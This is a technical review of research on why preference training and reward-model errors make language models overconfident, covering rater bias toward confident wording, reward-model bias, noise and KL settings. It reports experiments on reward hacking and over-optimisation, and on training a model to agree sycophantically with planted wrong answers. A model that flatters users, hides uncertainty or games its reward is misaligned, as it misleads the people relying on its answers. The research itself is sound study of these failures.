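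The researchers then compared training stages and found that pretrained and instruction-tuned models used more weakeners than strengtheners, while models trained with RLHF generally did the reverse. This suggests that RLHF caused the change, but the comparison doesn't establish this. The Llama 2 chat models had gone through both SFT and RLHF, and the smallest of them still used more weakeners. In the GPT family, the instruction-tuned model was text-davinci-002, which OpenAI had apparently trained on highly rated samples. Human ratings had probably influenced that model already, yet it also used more weakeners than strengtheners.

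Pretrained models don't necessarily hedge in the right places. In *MetaFaith*, Liu, Yona and colleagues (2025) scored how closely the decisiveness of a model's wording matched its confidence in each claim, as estimated by sampling. A perfect match scores 1, and a model that never hedges scores about 0.5. When not asked to express uncertainty, the pretrained Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.47 and its chat version 0.52. Tulu-3-8B scored 0.40 after SFT, 0.40 after DPO and 0.38 after further reinforcement learning. Preference training may make hedges rarer, but these scores are little evidence that it destroys a good match between wording and confidence.

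*Relying on the Unreliable* searched four public preference datasets for the same phrases to see what raters had rewarded. The datasets included OpenAI's comparisons of summaries and Anthropic's data on helpfulness and harmlessness. The table combines the results with those of two other tests, explained below.

| Wording | Share of chosen texts | Share of rejected texts | How often people relied on it | Mean reward-model score |
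|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain statement | – | – | 86% | 4.03 |
| Strengthener | 2.72% | 2.95% | 89% | 0.82 |
| Weakener | 4.47% | 5.02% | 10% | −1.86 |

The raters in this audit disfavoured hedges but did not favour emphatic certainty, although people often cite the audit as proof that raters like confident language. Strengtheners were also more common in the rejected texts. In direct comparisons, raters chose plain texts 9% more often than strengthened ones. They chose weakened texts 9% less often than plain ones and 8% less often than strengthened ones.

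The bias against hedges is also small. If weakeners occurred independently in the two texts of a pair, the rates in the table would mean that a hedged text beat an unhedged one about 47% of the time, which is a reward gap of about 0.12 in the Bradley-Terry model. Training can still amplify the bias. If the reference model hedged an answer half the time, the odds formula for the exact optimum with $\beta = 0.1$ implies that the trained model would hedge it about 23% of the time.

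Some of this apparent bias against hedging may be a preference for correct answers. In the tests on MMLU, hedged answers were wrong more often than emphatic ones. If the same was true of the texts in the preference datasets, raters who cared only about accuracy would also have rejected hedged texts more often. The audit did not control for correctness, so it can't separate a dislike of hedging from a dislike of wrong answers.

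A preference for plain statements can still make a model seem overconfident, because people take such statements as a sign of certainty. In a separate experiment, 25 participants saw questions about obscure capital cities and only the opening words of an AI's reply, then chose whether to rely on the answer or look it up. They relied on plain statements almost as often as on strengthened ones.

People can learn how much to rely on hedges if they find out which answers were right. In another version of the experiment, hedges always accompanied wrong answers, and participants got feedback after every question. They made the right choice 97% of the time. Preference raters normally don't get this feedback.

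The last column of the table comes from a reward model trained on the same four datasets. The researchers gave it questions about capital cities, with responses such as "I think it's" that stopped before naming a city. Strengtheners scored 2.7 higher than weakeners, which predicts that raters would choose the strengthener 94% of the time. The raters' own bias was far smaller, so the reward model may have exaggerated it, though these fragments probably differ a lot from its training data.

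### Confident errors are harder to spot

Raters also judge facts partly by tone. In *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had five models summarise news articles, write product descriptions and answer how-to questions. For some responses, a hidden instruction told the models to sound either cautious and uncertain or authoritative and persuasive. The rest had no instruction about tone. Crowdworkers marked the errors in each response, and the researchers checked a subset themselves. The table shows the share of responses, excluding refusals, marked as containing a factual error.

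| Tone of response | Marked by crowdworkers | Marked by researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Unchanged | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowdworkers ranked the three tones in the opposite order from the researchers. They reported more than half as many errors as the researchers did in cautious responses, but about a tenth as many in assertive ones. Cautious responses may have contained fewer errors because they were shorter and made fewer claims.

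The researchers' figures are rough because they checked only 300 responses for factual errors, about 60 for each of the five hidden instructions, two of which varied the complexity of the language. The difference between 12.5% and 24.6% may therefore be only about eight responses. The crowdworkers' figures come from many more responses, and the main finding, that crowdworkers missed most errors in assertive text, doesn't depend on that difference.

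The crowdworkers missed these errors even though their instructions asked them to check facts using Wikipedia or Google. They may not have had time. They earned £0.60 for each pair of responses, so at the median pay of over £13 an hour, a typical pair would have taken less than three minutes. In that time they had to read both responses and check each one for seven kinds of error.

Raters' general impressions of a response also affected how they judged its facts. Some pairs included a response that the same model had written for a different prompt. Raters marked these responses as factually wrong more often, although being irrelevant doesn't make a response's claims less true.

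A separate group gave each response an overall quality score from 1 to 5, using whatever criteria they liked. These scores had a correlation of 0.68 with assertiveness. Telling a model to sound assertive raised its scores only slightly, while telling it to sound cautious produced the lowest scores. This fits the audit of preference data, in which raters also penalised hedges more than they rewarded emphasis. But the cautious instruction told models to act as if they were unfamiliar with the topic, which made some responses less useful as well as less assertive. For example, when asked how to make sloe gin, one model said it didn't know much about it and explained ordinary gin instead.

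In an earlier round of ratings, refusing a reasonable request lowered the overall score more than any other error, and factual errors lowered it much less. If preference raters have the same priorities, a model that declines to answer when it is unsure will lose more reward than one that guesses and is sometimes wrong.

### Unstable preferences and a taste for the familiar

Some ratings may not reflect a settled opinion. In *Position*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that raters often construct a preference when someone asks for one, using whatever stands out at that moment. They examined cases where the same person rated very similar material twice on a 100-point scale. The two ratings differed by at least 15 points in 20% of cases in PRISM, a dataset of conversations with chatbots, and in 36% of cases in PluriHarms, which covers harmful requests.

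In one example from Ghafouri and colleagues, a rater gave a chatbot's neutral reply to "Is Kanye a good role model?" 87 points on one occasion and 54 on another. The researchers suggest that the rater saw the reply as balanced the first time and evasive the second. If so, instructions might influence how raters judge hedges by drawing attention to one of those readings. But this is one case about a matter of opinion, and their experiments didn't test calibration.

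Raters who have no real preference may make a model overconfident if they rely on a consistent cue, such as a confident tone. Random inconsistency alone wouldn't have this effect. Suppose raters would choose A over B 80% of the time, but decide 30% of comparisons by a coin flip. They would then choose A 71% of the time, and the reward gap would fall from 1.39 to 0.90, so training would favour A less strongly. Ghafouri and colleagues note that adding an "I don't know" option to surveys can dramatically change the distribution of answers. Adding one to preference tasks might remove some choices that raters would otherwise base on tone.

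Familiarity is another possible cue. Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, use the term typicality bias for people's tendency to prefer familiar text, and propose it as a cause of lost variety in model output. Suppose raters add a bonus of $\alpha \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$ for text that the reference model considers likely, on top of the reward $r_0(y)$ that they would otherwise give. The exact optimum is then

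$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{\,1+\alpha/\beta}\,e^{r_0(y)/\beta}.$$

If raters otherwise value two answers equally, their preference for familiar text (typicality bias) causes the sharpening described earlier. Even a weak preference matters if $\beta$ is small. Typicality bias could therefore raise token and sampling confidence even if no response contains a hedge.

### What instructions ask raters to reward

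Instructions can change how a rater weighs a confident tone against accuracy. A useful test is to have raters compare a hedged correct answer with an unhedged wrong one.

OpenAI told raters in InstructGPT's final evaluation that, for most tasks, "being truthful and harmless is more important than being helpful". A truthful response "contains accurate information, and doesn't mislead the user". A rater who knew the facts should therefore choose the hedged correct answer. In low-stakes tasks, however, a response could win if it was much more helpful and only slightly less truthful. The published extract of this guidance includes no instruction to look up unfamiliar facts.

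The guidance didn't always favour hedging. For example, if a user asked why Hillary Clinton went to jail, the model was supposed to point out that she didn't, rather than reply "It's not totally clear".

During training, however, OpenAI had told raters to put helpfulness first. Under that rule, a fluent wrong answer could more easily beat a hesitant correct one, especially if the rater didn't notice the error. Yet OpenAI's researchers found that InstructGPT sometimes hedged too much. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that there was no way to predict the result accurately. The researchers suspected this was partly because they had told raters to reward "epistemic humility". They didn't test this, but if they were right, rater instructions can also make a model's wording underconfident.

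Liu and colleagues instead asked three graduate students in language processing which of two sets of responses conveyed a model's confidence in a "more helpful, reliable, and informative manner". Each set contained three responses from the same model. One set came from a simple request to express uncertainty and the other from the team's more elaborate prompt. The students chose the set from the elaborate prompt 83% of the time.

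Raters in this task judged how well the responses conveyed uncertainty, not whether they were correct. They would probably favour a hedged correct answer over a confident wrong one, but a hedged wrong answer could also win. The automatic score that Liu and colleagues used can even favour a confident error. A model that gives the same wrong answer in every sample and never hedges gets the top score of 1, because its wording matches its sampling confidence. Training on this score alone would make a model's wording reflect its sampling confidence, whether or not that confidence was justified.

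| Instructions | What raters should value | Hedged correct answer against confident wrong one |
|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT, training | Helpfulness first | The wrong answer may win if it seems more helpful |
| InstructGPT, final evaluation | Truth and harmlessness first on most tasks | The correct answer should win if the rater knows the facts |
| Hosking and colleagues, overall score | Whatever the rater considers important | Depends on the rater's own taste |
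| Hosking and colleagues, error check | Each kind of error separately, with facts looked up | The correct answer should do better if raters really check |
| Liu and colleagues | How well the wording conveys uncertainty | The hedged answer will probably win, even if it is wrong |

### Would different instructions produce a better calibrated model?

Some evidence suggests that instructions change ratings. Hosking and colleagues also asked the people who checked responses against a list of errors to give each response an overall score. These scores were more closely related to nearly every kind of error than scores from people who had never seen the list. The researchers conclude that the list primed the raters. But the same people marked the errors and gave the scores, so their two judgements might have agreed more closely even if the list didn't change their priorities.

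No published study seems to have randomly assigned instructions to raters, trained a model on each group's choices, and compared the models' calibration. Without such an experiment, researchers can't tell how much overconfidence comes from the instructions and how much from raters' own habits. Existing comparisons changed other things along with the instructions. Liu and colleagues, for example, used different instructions from OpenAI's, but also different raters and responses. When OpenAI's researchers described InstructGPT in 2022, they called for more work on how instructions affect model behaviour.

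Instructions that rewarded well-placed hedges might not fix every kind of overconfidence. As with the Brier reward, a model could learn to write "probably Canberra" when a hedge is warranted while the probability it assigns to "Canberra" still rises towards 1.

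## Do errors in the reward model produce overconfidence?

Errors in the reward model can make a language model overconfident, and the best evidence that this happens in practice concerns stated confidence. One kind of error is bias, where the reward model scores confident wording higher whether or not the answer is right. Another is noise, where the reward model favours no style but may, by chance, score the worse answer higher on any given question.

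### How bias and noise reach the trained model

At the exact optimum of the KL-penalised objective, a reward advantage of $b$ multiplies the odds of a response by $e^{b/\beta}$. Suppose the reward model adds 0.5 to every response that ends with "Confidence: 10", meaning full confidence. At $\beta = 0.1$, training multiplies the odds of that ending by $e^5$, or about 148. If 10% of responses had that ending before training, 94% would have it afterwards. Even a bonus of 0.1 would raise the share to 23%. Right and wrong answers get the same bonus, so the ending becomes more common on both.

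A reward model's bias towards confident wording can inflate stated confidence without changing answer-token confidence. If the reference model is equally likely to add "Confidence: 10" to "Canberra" and to "Sydney", the extra reward favours both answers equally, so their relative probabilities stay the same.

Including a scoring rule in the reward limits the overconfidence that a biased reward model can cause. Under Damani and colleagues' Brier reward, a model with a chance $a$ of being right maximises its expected reward by stating a confidence of $q = a$. If a biased reward model adds a bonus of $b\,q$, the best stated confidence becomes $a + b/2$, so $b = 0.2$ makes the model overstate its confidence by only 10 percentage points.

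Bias can also be present in a reward that is highest for an honest number. Tan and colleagues class a reward as biased towards overconfidence if it penalises overstatement less than an equal understatement. One of their rewards has an expected value proportional to

$$(ak+1)\ln(qk+1) - qk,$$

which peaks at $q = a$ for any positive $k$. With $k = 10$ and $a = 0.7$, stating 90% costs 0.013 after scaling, and stating 50% costs 0.018. A reward for correctness alone has no bias by this definition, although it left the most overconfidence in the experiments described earlier.

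Noise has a different route. Take a question on which the reference model gives two answers 50% each, and suppose the reward model has no real information about which is right. Its reward gap $D$ is then pure error, which averages zero across questions. On a single question the error is fixed, because the reward model returns the same score whenever it reads the same text, so drawing more samples doesn't average it away. Training favours whichever answer the error happens to favour, with an average confidence of

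$$\mathbb{E}\big[\sigma(|D|/\beta)\big].$$

If $\beta = 0.1$ and $D$ is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.2, this average is about 78%. The favoured answer is right only half the time, so the calibration gap is +0.28. In the next table, the noise stays the same and $\beta$ varies.

| β | Noise divided by β | Mean confidence in favoured answer | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 60% | 50% |
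| 0.2 | 1 | 67% | 50% |
| 0.1 | 2 | 78% | 50% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 87% | 50% |

The effect of noise in the reward model depends on how large the noise is relative to $\beta$, so a reward model that causes little overconfidence at one value of $\beta$ could cause severe overconfidence at another.

When the reference model already has some information about the answer, noise causes overconfidence mainly by lowering accuracy. Suppose the reference model gives answer A a probability of 80%, and A is correct on 80% of such questions. With the same noise and $\beta = 0.1$, the trained model's preferred answer switches to B on 24% of them. Accuracy falls from 80% to 65%, while mean confidence in the preferred answer rises only from 80% to 81%, so the model becomes overconfident by 16 points.

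Mistaken labels produce noise of this kind only when data are limited. The previous section showed that raters who decide some comparisons by a coin flip shrink the reward gap, which by itself weakens training's push towards one answer. A reward model with unlimited data would learn the smaller gap exactly, but one with a finite dataset also fits some of the random errors in the labels. *Two Minds Better Than One* (2025) trained one reward model on ordinary preference data and another after randomly flipping 30% of the labels, then ran PPO against each. The policy trained on the noisy rewards had a larger KL divergence from the reference model, and its win rate was 48.7%, against 74.3% for the other. Smaller reward gaps alone would have kept it closer to the reference model, so the fitted errors probably mattered more here. The larger divergence doesn't establish overconfidence, however,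 because a model can also diverge by changing its style.

### Do reward models score high confidence higher?

The most detailed study of bias comes from Leng, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*. They used RewardBench, a benchmark with nearly 3,000 pairs of responses, each with one marked as better (chosen) and one as worse (rejected). They added a prompt asking for a confidence score from 0 to 10 and attached random scores to the responses, 7 to 10 for high confidence and 0 to 3 for low. They compared four conditions:

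- The original pairs, with no scores attached.
- The chosen response with a high score against the same response with a low one.
- The rejected response with a high score against the same response with a low one.
- The rejected response with a high score against the chosen response with a low one.

The table shows how often each reward model gave the higher reward to the response named in the column heading. The Tulu model was trained with DPO, so its own probabilities serve as its reward. The last row shows the Llama-3 reward model after a correction described below.

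| Reward model | Chosen, no scores | Chosen response, high score | Rejected response, high score | Rejected and high, against chosen and low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArmoRM | 92% | 97% | 87% | 59% |
| Tulu-2-DPO-7B | 75% | 60% | 59% | 36% |
| Llama-3 reward model | 83% | 97% | 94% | 52% |
| Llama-3 reward model, corrected | 82% | 64% | 38% | 31% |

A developer would want a good response to earn a higher reward when it expresses high confidence. However, the uncorrected Llama-3 model also favoured the high confidence score for 94% of rejected responses, which shows a bias. In the last condition, the confidence scores led ArmoRM to choose the worse response in 59% of pairs, compared with 8% when there were no scores. Leng and colleagues found a bias in the same direction in every reward model they tested.

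A rejected response can still be true, though. In one of their examples, the question is how to detail a car, and the rejected response describes washing, polishing, waxing and vacuuming. A high confidence score would be reasonable for that response, even though the benchmark marks it as the worse of two. Some of the apparent bias may therefore come from the benchmark's labels.

The bias also depended on the prompt. When the researchers attached confidence scores that the prompt hadn't asked for, the bias was weaker in most models and reversed in one, StableLM-2-12B-Chat. That model gave the higher reward to the low score in about 60% of comparisons, for both chosen and rejected responses. A reward model may have been trained on very few responses that end in a confidence score, so its reaction to one could depend heavily on context.

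The counts show which version the reward model scored higher but not by how much, and the effect on training depends on the size of the difference relative to $\beta$. They also don't show whether the reward model's preference for high confidence scores is an error. Nobody gave the same pairs to human raters, who might have favoured high confidence scores too, in which case the reward model would have reproduced their preference correctly. The earlier audit of hedging suggests some exaggeration, since its reward model penalised hedges far more than raters did, but the audit used different texts.

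### What happened when researchers corrected the bias

Leng and colleagues went on to train language models with and without the bias. They started from SFT versions of Llama3-8B and Mistral-7B and compared five conditions:

- **SFT**: the starting model.
- **PPO**: ordinary PPO on 20,480 prompts, none with the added request for a confidence score.
- **PPO†**: the same, except that a quarter of the single-turn prompts asked for a score.
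- **PPO-M**: the same prompts as PPO†, with a corrected reward model.
- **PPO-C**: prompts that include confidence requests, with the original reward model and an adjustment to its reward.

To correct the reward model for PPO-M, they fine-tuned it on responses with random scores attached, using the loss

$$-\log\sigma\big(r(y_w^{\text{high}}) - r(y_w^{\text{low}})\big) - \log\sigma\big(r(y_l^{\text{low}}) - r(y_l^{\text{high}})\big).$$

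This raises the reward for high confidence in a chosen response $y_w$ and for low confidence in a rejected response $y_l$. Comparing PPO† with PPO-M is the cleanest test of bias, because they use the same prompts and optimiser settings and differ only in the reward model.

The table gives results for stated confidence on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, when the models answered directly. The last column again estimates mean confidence as accuracy plus ECE.

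| Model and training | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Estimated mean confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B, SFT | 71.8% | 0.208 | 0.589 | 93% |
| Llama3-8B, PPO | 76.4% | 0.173 | 0.582 | 94% |
| Llama3-8B, PPO† | 77.5% | 0.222 | 0.511 | 100% |
| Llama3-8B, PPO-M | 77.1% | 0.121 | 0.557 | 89% |
| Llama3-8B, PPO-C | 77.0% | 0.046 | 0.584 | 82% |
| Mistral-7B, SFT | 77.4% | 0.163 | 0.560 | 94% |
| Mistral-7B, PPO | 77.5% | 0.177 | 0.559 | 95% |
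| Mistral-7B, PPO† | 77.6% | 0.185 | 0.567 | 96% |
| Mistral-7B, PPO-M | 76.3% | 0.116 | 0.530 | 88% |
| Mistral-7B, PPO-C | 75.9% | 0.131 | 0.543 | 89% |

The results give little support to the claim in the paper's summary that ordinary PPO makes stated confidence worse, raising ECE and lowering AUROC compared with SFT. Across both models, six question sets and two styles of answering (directly or after written reasoning), PPO raised ECE in 11 of 24 comparisons and lowered it in 13. AUROC fell in 15 of the 24. On CommonsenseQA, for example, Llama's ECE fell because accuracy rose by nearly five points while confidence rose by about one.

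That is a weak test of reward bias, however, because the prompts in ordinary PPO didn't ask for a confidence score, so the reward model had few chances to reward one. PPO† added those requests, and the Llama model then seems to have claimed nearly full confidence on every CommonsenseQA question, which also explains its AUROC of close to 0.5. PPO† had a higher ECE than ordinary PPO in 9 of Llama's 12 comparisons but in only 6 of Mistral's 12. Leng and colleagues set the KL coefficient to 0.01 for Llama and 0.05 for Mistral, and the weaker penalty would have let the same bias change Llama more. The two runs also used different reward models and learning rates, which could equally explain the difference.

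Correcting the reward model lowered ECE in all 24 comparisons between PPO† and PPO-M, by 0.08 on average. Accuracy rose by less than one point on average, so nearly all of the improvement came from lower stated confidence. This is good evidence that the way a reward model scores confidence affects how much confidence the trained model states.

The correction did less to improve how well the models' confidence scores separated right answers from wrong ones. AUROC averaged 0.56 with PPO-M and 0.53 with PPO†, and it fell in five of six comparisons when Mistral answered directly. On TruthfulQA, the PPO model put much of its probability on a confidence score of 10, and the PPO-M model favoured 9. Replacing every 10 with a 9 reduces overconfidence but adds no information about which answers are right.

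A later paper, *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026), describes the same problem when the reward contains an explicit calibration term. The researchers sampled ten responses per maths question from three open models, and fewer than 5% of the responses stated confidence below 0.5. Reinforcement learning lowered ECE but mostly moved probability among a few high confidence values. An optimiser can reinforce only the responses a model produces, so it is hard to teach a model to state low confidence when it almost never does.

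The form of the correction may contribute as well. If a response has a chance $c$ of being a chosen one, the loss is lowest when the reward for high confidence exceeds that for low confidence by $\log\frac{c}{1-c}$. Exact optimisation would then multiply the odds of stating high confidence by

$$\left(\frac{c}{1-c}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

At $\beta = 0.1$ this is about 58 for $c = 0.6$ and over three billion for $c = 0.9$. A fully optimised model would state high confidence on nearly every response in both groups, although much more confidence is justified in one group than in the other.

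### How far does the correction explain the result?

PPO-M's reward model had more training than PPO†'s, as well as different training, so comparing the two doesn't fully isolate the effect of the different training. An ablation result is a more serious problem. When Leng and colleagues trained the Llama reward model on the correction loss and the ordinary preference loss together, the benefit almost disappeared. Averaged over the six question sets with direct answers, ECE was 0.453, close to PPO†'s 0.459 and well above PPO-M's 0.375. (The comparison uses the main results because the ablation's own row for the correction loss alone repeats the figures of a PPO-C variant.) If the combined loss also removed the bias, the bias can't be the whole explanation. The published tables give one figure per condition without error bars, so differences between training runs might account for part of the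 gap.

PPO-C offers separate evidence because it leaves the reward model alone. It removes the confidence score from the response, obtains the reward $\hat r$ for the rest, and compares this with a running average $\bar r$ of past rewards. With $s$ as the stated confidence on a scale from 0 to 1, the final reward is

$$r = \hat r + w(\hat r - \bar r)(s - 0.5).$$

The adjustment favours high stated confidence when a response's reward is above average and low stated confidence when it is below average. Raising the adjustment's strength $w$ from 0.5 to 1 and then 2 lowered Llama's ECE on CommonsenseQA from 0.155 to 0.115 and 0.046. ECE also fell at each step on four of the other five question sets. This steady trend makes a chance result less likely. But the adjustment is linear in the stated confidence $s$, so the best $s$ is always 0 or 1 unless the expected reward equals the average. It is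 therefore not a proper scoring rule, and the good calibration at $w = 2$ may depend on stopping training before the optimum.

Combining the corrected reward model (PPO-M) with PPO-C's adjustment produced worse calibration than using either alone. With direct answers, Llama's average ECE was 0.436 for the combination, 0.375 for PPO-M and 0.334 for PPO-C. Either correction can help, but the reasons aren't understood well enough to predict the effect of using both.

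A version of the method for DPO gave results consistent with those of PPO-M. Leng and colleagues trained existing DPO models further on preference pairs, with or without the extra terms for confidence scores. ECE was lower with the confidence terms in 22 of 24 comparisons, and both exceptions were for Mistral on SciQ, a set of science questions. For Mistral on CommonsenseQA with direct answers, further DPO without the terms cut ECE from 0.177 to 0.116, while training with them cut it to 0.051. Part of the improvement over the original DPO model therefore came from the new preference data.

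### Rewarding agreement with planted wrong answers

Sahoo (2026) deliberately built an error into the reward in *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning*. Each training prompt gave a trivia question, suggested a wrong answer and asked whether the model agreed. In one example, the user suggested that Keanu Reeves painted "The Dance Class". A reply earned 1 point for agreeing, lost 1 for disagreeing and earned 0.2 for anything else. It also earned about 0.09 for each of 11 listed expressions it used, such as "certainly" and "definitely", up to a total of 0.5.

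Sahoo trained Qwen3-8B on 3,000 such prompts using GRPO with $\beta = 0.1$, then measured its answer-token confidence on 1,000 MMLU questions that contained no suggested answers. The GRPO model's ECE was 0.103, compared with 0.097 before training and 0.099 for a control trained with SFT on correct answers. Neither difference was statistically significant (p = 0.38 and p = 0.41). Accuracy was similar in all three, at 54.9%, 55.6% and 53.9% respectively.

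This result is much weaker than the "calibration collapse" in the title, but it isn't strong evidence that biased rewards are harmless either. At first, the model corrected the planted answer in two of the three prompts that Sahoo inspected. He takes a rise in the training loss as a sign that the policy shifted, but a rising loss doesn't show how often the model came to agree with the planted answers. If it still disagreed most of the time, the experiment hardly tested the effect of the bad reward.

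The test also measured a different kind of confidence from the one the reward acted on. A bonus for certainty words can change how a model phrases its replies without changing the probabilities it assigns to A, B, C and D. A test of stated confidence might have found a larger effect. Finally, the statistical test shuffled the two models' results as if they came from separate sets of questions. Both models answered the same questions, so a paired test would probably have been more sensitive.

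Sahoo also rescaled each model's option probabilities with a fitted matrix, a more flexible adjustment than a single temperature. ECE on the remaining 800 questions fell to 0.042 for the GRPO model, 0.037 for the SFT model and 0.060 for the original. The difference of 0.005 between the GRPO and SFT models, which Sahoo interprets as lasting damage from the reward, is as small as the non-significant difference before the adjustment, and the original model had the highest ECE.

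### Reward over-optimisation and ensembles

Research on reward-model errors began with lost quality rather than overconfidence. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, let a large "gold" reward model stand in for human raters and trained smaller reward models on its choices. When they optimised a policy against a smaller model, that model's score kept rising, while the gold score rose at first and then fell. If $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the gold score under reinforcement learning roughly followed

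$$R(d) = d\,(a - b\log d),$$

with constants $a$ and $b$ that depended on the reward model. This decline is called over-optimisation. The 80:20 example above has a small version of it, since training raises the reward model's score while accuracy falls from 80% to 65%.

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) tested training several reward models from different random seeds and optimising a cautious combination of their scores, such as the lowest. This reduced over-optimisation, including when a quarter of the preference labels were flipped.

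Neither study measured whether the trained model's confidence matched its accuracy, but the calculations above suggest what an ensemble could do. Averaging four reward models with independent errors halves the noise. Reducing its standard deviation from 0.2 to 0.1 lowers mean confidence on the 50:50 questions from 78% to 67% at $\beta = 0.1$. If all four models give a bonus of 0.5 for stating high confidence, the average keeps that bonus, and the odds of stating high confidence still rise by a factor of 148. Leng and colleagues found the bias in every reward model they tested, so an ensemble would probably help more with noise than with bias. Reward models that share a pretrained starting point or preference data may make many of the same random errors, so averaging them would remove less noise.

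### Does a reward model's accuracy predict the calibration it causes?

Developers usually compare reward models by how often they pick the better response in a benchmark pair. In a rough check using Leng and colleagues' counts for 14 of their reward models, the models that were more accurate by this measure were, if anything, more biased towards high confidence. The correlation between accuracy on the original pairs and the share of rejected responses that scored higher with high confidence was about 0.46.

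| Reward model | Accuracy on original pairs | High score favoured on rejected responses |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 93% | 82% |
| ArmoRM | 92% | 87% |
| Llama-3 reward model | 83% | 94% |
| Tulu-2-DPO-7B | 75% | 59% |
| UltraRM-13b | 68% | 55% |
| Ziya-LLaMA-7B-Reward | 66% | 89% |

With only 14 models, a correlation of this size could be chance. Some of the less accurate models may also have barely responded to the confidence score, as UltraRM's near-even split suggests. That would make them look less biased without making them better at judging confidence.

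The corrected Llama-3 reward model is a more direct counterexample. It ranked 82% of the original pairs correctly and the uncorrected model ranked 83% correctly, yet the policies trained with the two models differed in ECE by about 0.09 on average. Testing on benchmark pairs without confidence statements can't reveal a bias that such statements trigger. Accuracy also doesn't measure the size of the reward gap between two responses, which determines how far training shifts the odds of one over the other.

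A reward model's accuracy is an imperfect guide even to the reward a policy will reach. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) found that a more accurate reward model can produce a worse policy within a fixed training budget if it gives similar scores to most of the policy's responses. This was true even of the true reward, and in some settings policies improved more slowly with it than with an imperfect substitute. A less accurate reward model might therefore change a policy more in the same number of steps, so the policy would pick up any bias in the reward model faster.

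Checking the reward on the responses a policy produces during training is probably more informative than checking it on a fixed benchmark. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) did this with Qwen3-1.7B, where the reward was a judge model's estimated probability that an answer is correct. Over 25,600 responses per run, the paper's judge had an ECE of 0.074, compared with 0.141 for an ordinary judge built on the same model. The average reward never rose above the policy's true accuracy, so the policy didn't find answers that the judge systematically overrated. These figures describe the judge's calibration, but a policy rewarded by a perfectly calibrated judge can still put too much probability on its best guess.

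## Which optimiser settings change calibration?

Researchers have measured effects on calibration from the strength of the KL penalty, the length of training and the way GRPO scales its advantages. For most other settings, they have measured response quality or entropy instead, so any effect on calibration is an inference.

### The KL coefficient

A smaller β weakens the penalty, so the reward can move the model further and random errors in the reward model have a larger effect. *Beyond Reverse KL* tested this most directly and found that calibration error grew less under a stronger penalty.

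Developers have usually chosen the KL coefficient, β, by the quality of the responses. When OpenAI trained InstructGPT, its researchers tried a range of values and had people rate the resulting models. Ratings were best at about 0.01 to 0.02 and poor at both 0 and 2. This comparison didn't measure calibration, so it doesn't show whether the best-rated models were also the best calibrated.

They may well not have been, because overconfidence costs very little KL. In the earlier example, training with β = 1 raised an answer from 80% to 94%. The KL divergence of that change is

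$$0.94\ln\frac{0.94}{0.80} + 0.06\ln\frac{0.06}{0.20} \approx 0.08.$$

If the answer is one token in a response of 200 and nothing else changes, the average divergence from the reference model is 0.0004 per token. A model can therefore stay close to the reference model on average and still become much more confident at the few tokens that determine the answer.

Values of β are also hard to compare between studies. *Reverse-Engineering the Reader* (2024) used coefficients of up to 500 because its reward, a negative squared error, was large. Even with the same β and reward, the result depends on how the code estimates the KL term. *Better Estimation of the Kullback--Leibler Divergence Between Language Models* (2025) compared the usual estimate, from the sampled tokens alone, with a less noisy one. Across 18 models per estimator, with β between 0.01 and 0.1, those trained with the less noisy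 estimate appeared on the frontier of reward against KL 76% of the time.

A stronger penalty can also undo the improvement that training was meant to produce. *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (2026) tested seven penalty values from 0 to 0.05 on instructions that a program can check. Larger values protected response quality, but values large enough to return quality to its starting level left little of the improvement in following instructions. Calibration may involve a similar trade-off, though none of these three papers measured it.

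### Dropping the penalty, and training with LoRA

In *Exploring the impact of low-rank adaptation on the performance, efficiency, and regularization*, Sun, Gupta and Iyyer (2023) ran PPO on a fine-tuned LLaMA-7B, using LoRA to train about 0.2% of the weights. They varied the penalty or left it out, and used language models to compare the responses with those of text-davinci-003. They also had the trained models write biographies and measured the share of factual claims that were correct.

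| Training | Win rate | Correct claims | Claims per biography |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only, all weights | 37.0% | 39.7% | 19.3 |
| PPO, all weights, KL penalty | 46.7% | 34.5% | 37.1 |
| PPO, LoRA, KL penalty | 47.5% | 39.4% | 26.7 |
| PPO, LoRA, Jensen-Shannon penalty | 49.8% | 38.2% | 30.7 |
| PPO, LoRA, no penalty | 48.2% | 38.4% | 33.9 |

The Jensen-Shannon penalty, which compares the trained model and the reference model with the average of the two, gave the highest win rate. Removing the penalty did not lower the win rate, but after 180 steps the model had drifted about six times as far from the reference model as it did under the standard KL penalty. Win rates are evidently a poor guide to drift, and so probably to any loss of calibration that comes with it.

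Sun and colleagues suggest that LoRA limits drift by itself, because most of the weights stay frozen. They lacked the computing power to test this by training all the weights without a penalty. Their comparison of LoRA with full training also used another team's released model, which had been trained for fewer steps.

The biography scores measure accuracy, not confidence. A smaller share of the fully trained PPO model's claims was correct than of the SFT model's, so if it wrote as assuredly, its wording was more overconfident. The best evidence on how LoRA affects calibration is still Zhu and colleagues' finding that it did less damage than full training during SFT.

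LoRA runs also differ in their settings. When Sun and colleagues reduced the correction's scaling factor from 64 to 1, the win rate fell by about six points. A LoRA run may show no effect on calibration only because training hardly changed the model.

### Mixing in pretraining data

For some versions of InstructGPT, OpenAI added the log loss on pretraining text to the PPO objective. Because log loss is lowest when predicted probabilities match the true ones, this term should protect calibration, at least on text like the pretraining data.

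OpenAI mixed pretraining data into PPO to stop the model from losing other abilities. With worked examples, GPT-3 scored 35.3 on DROP, a reading test. The score fell to 27.8 after PPO alone, but only to 33.3 after PPO with the pretraining data. In the smallest model, raising the KL penalty coefficient β to 2, a hundred times its default, didn't repair the losses.

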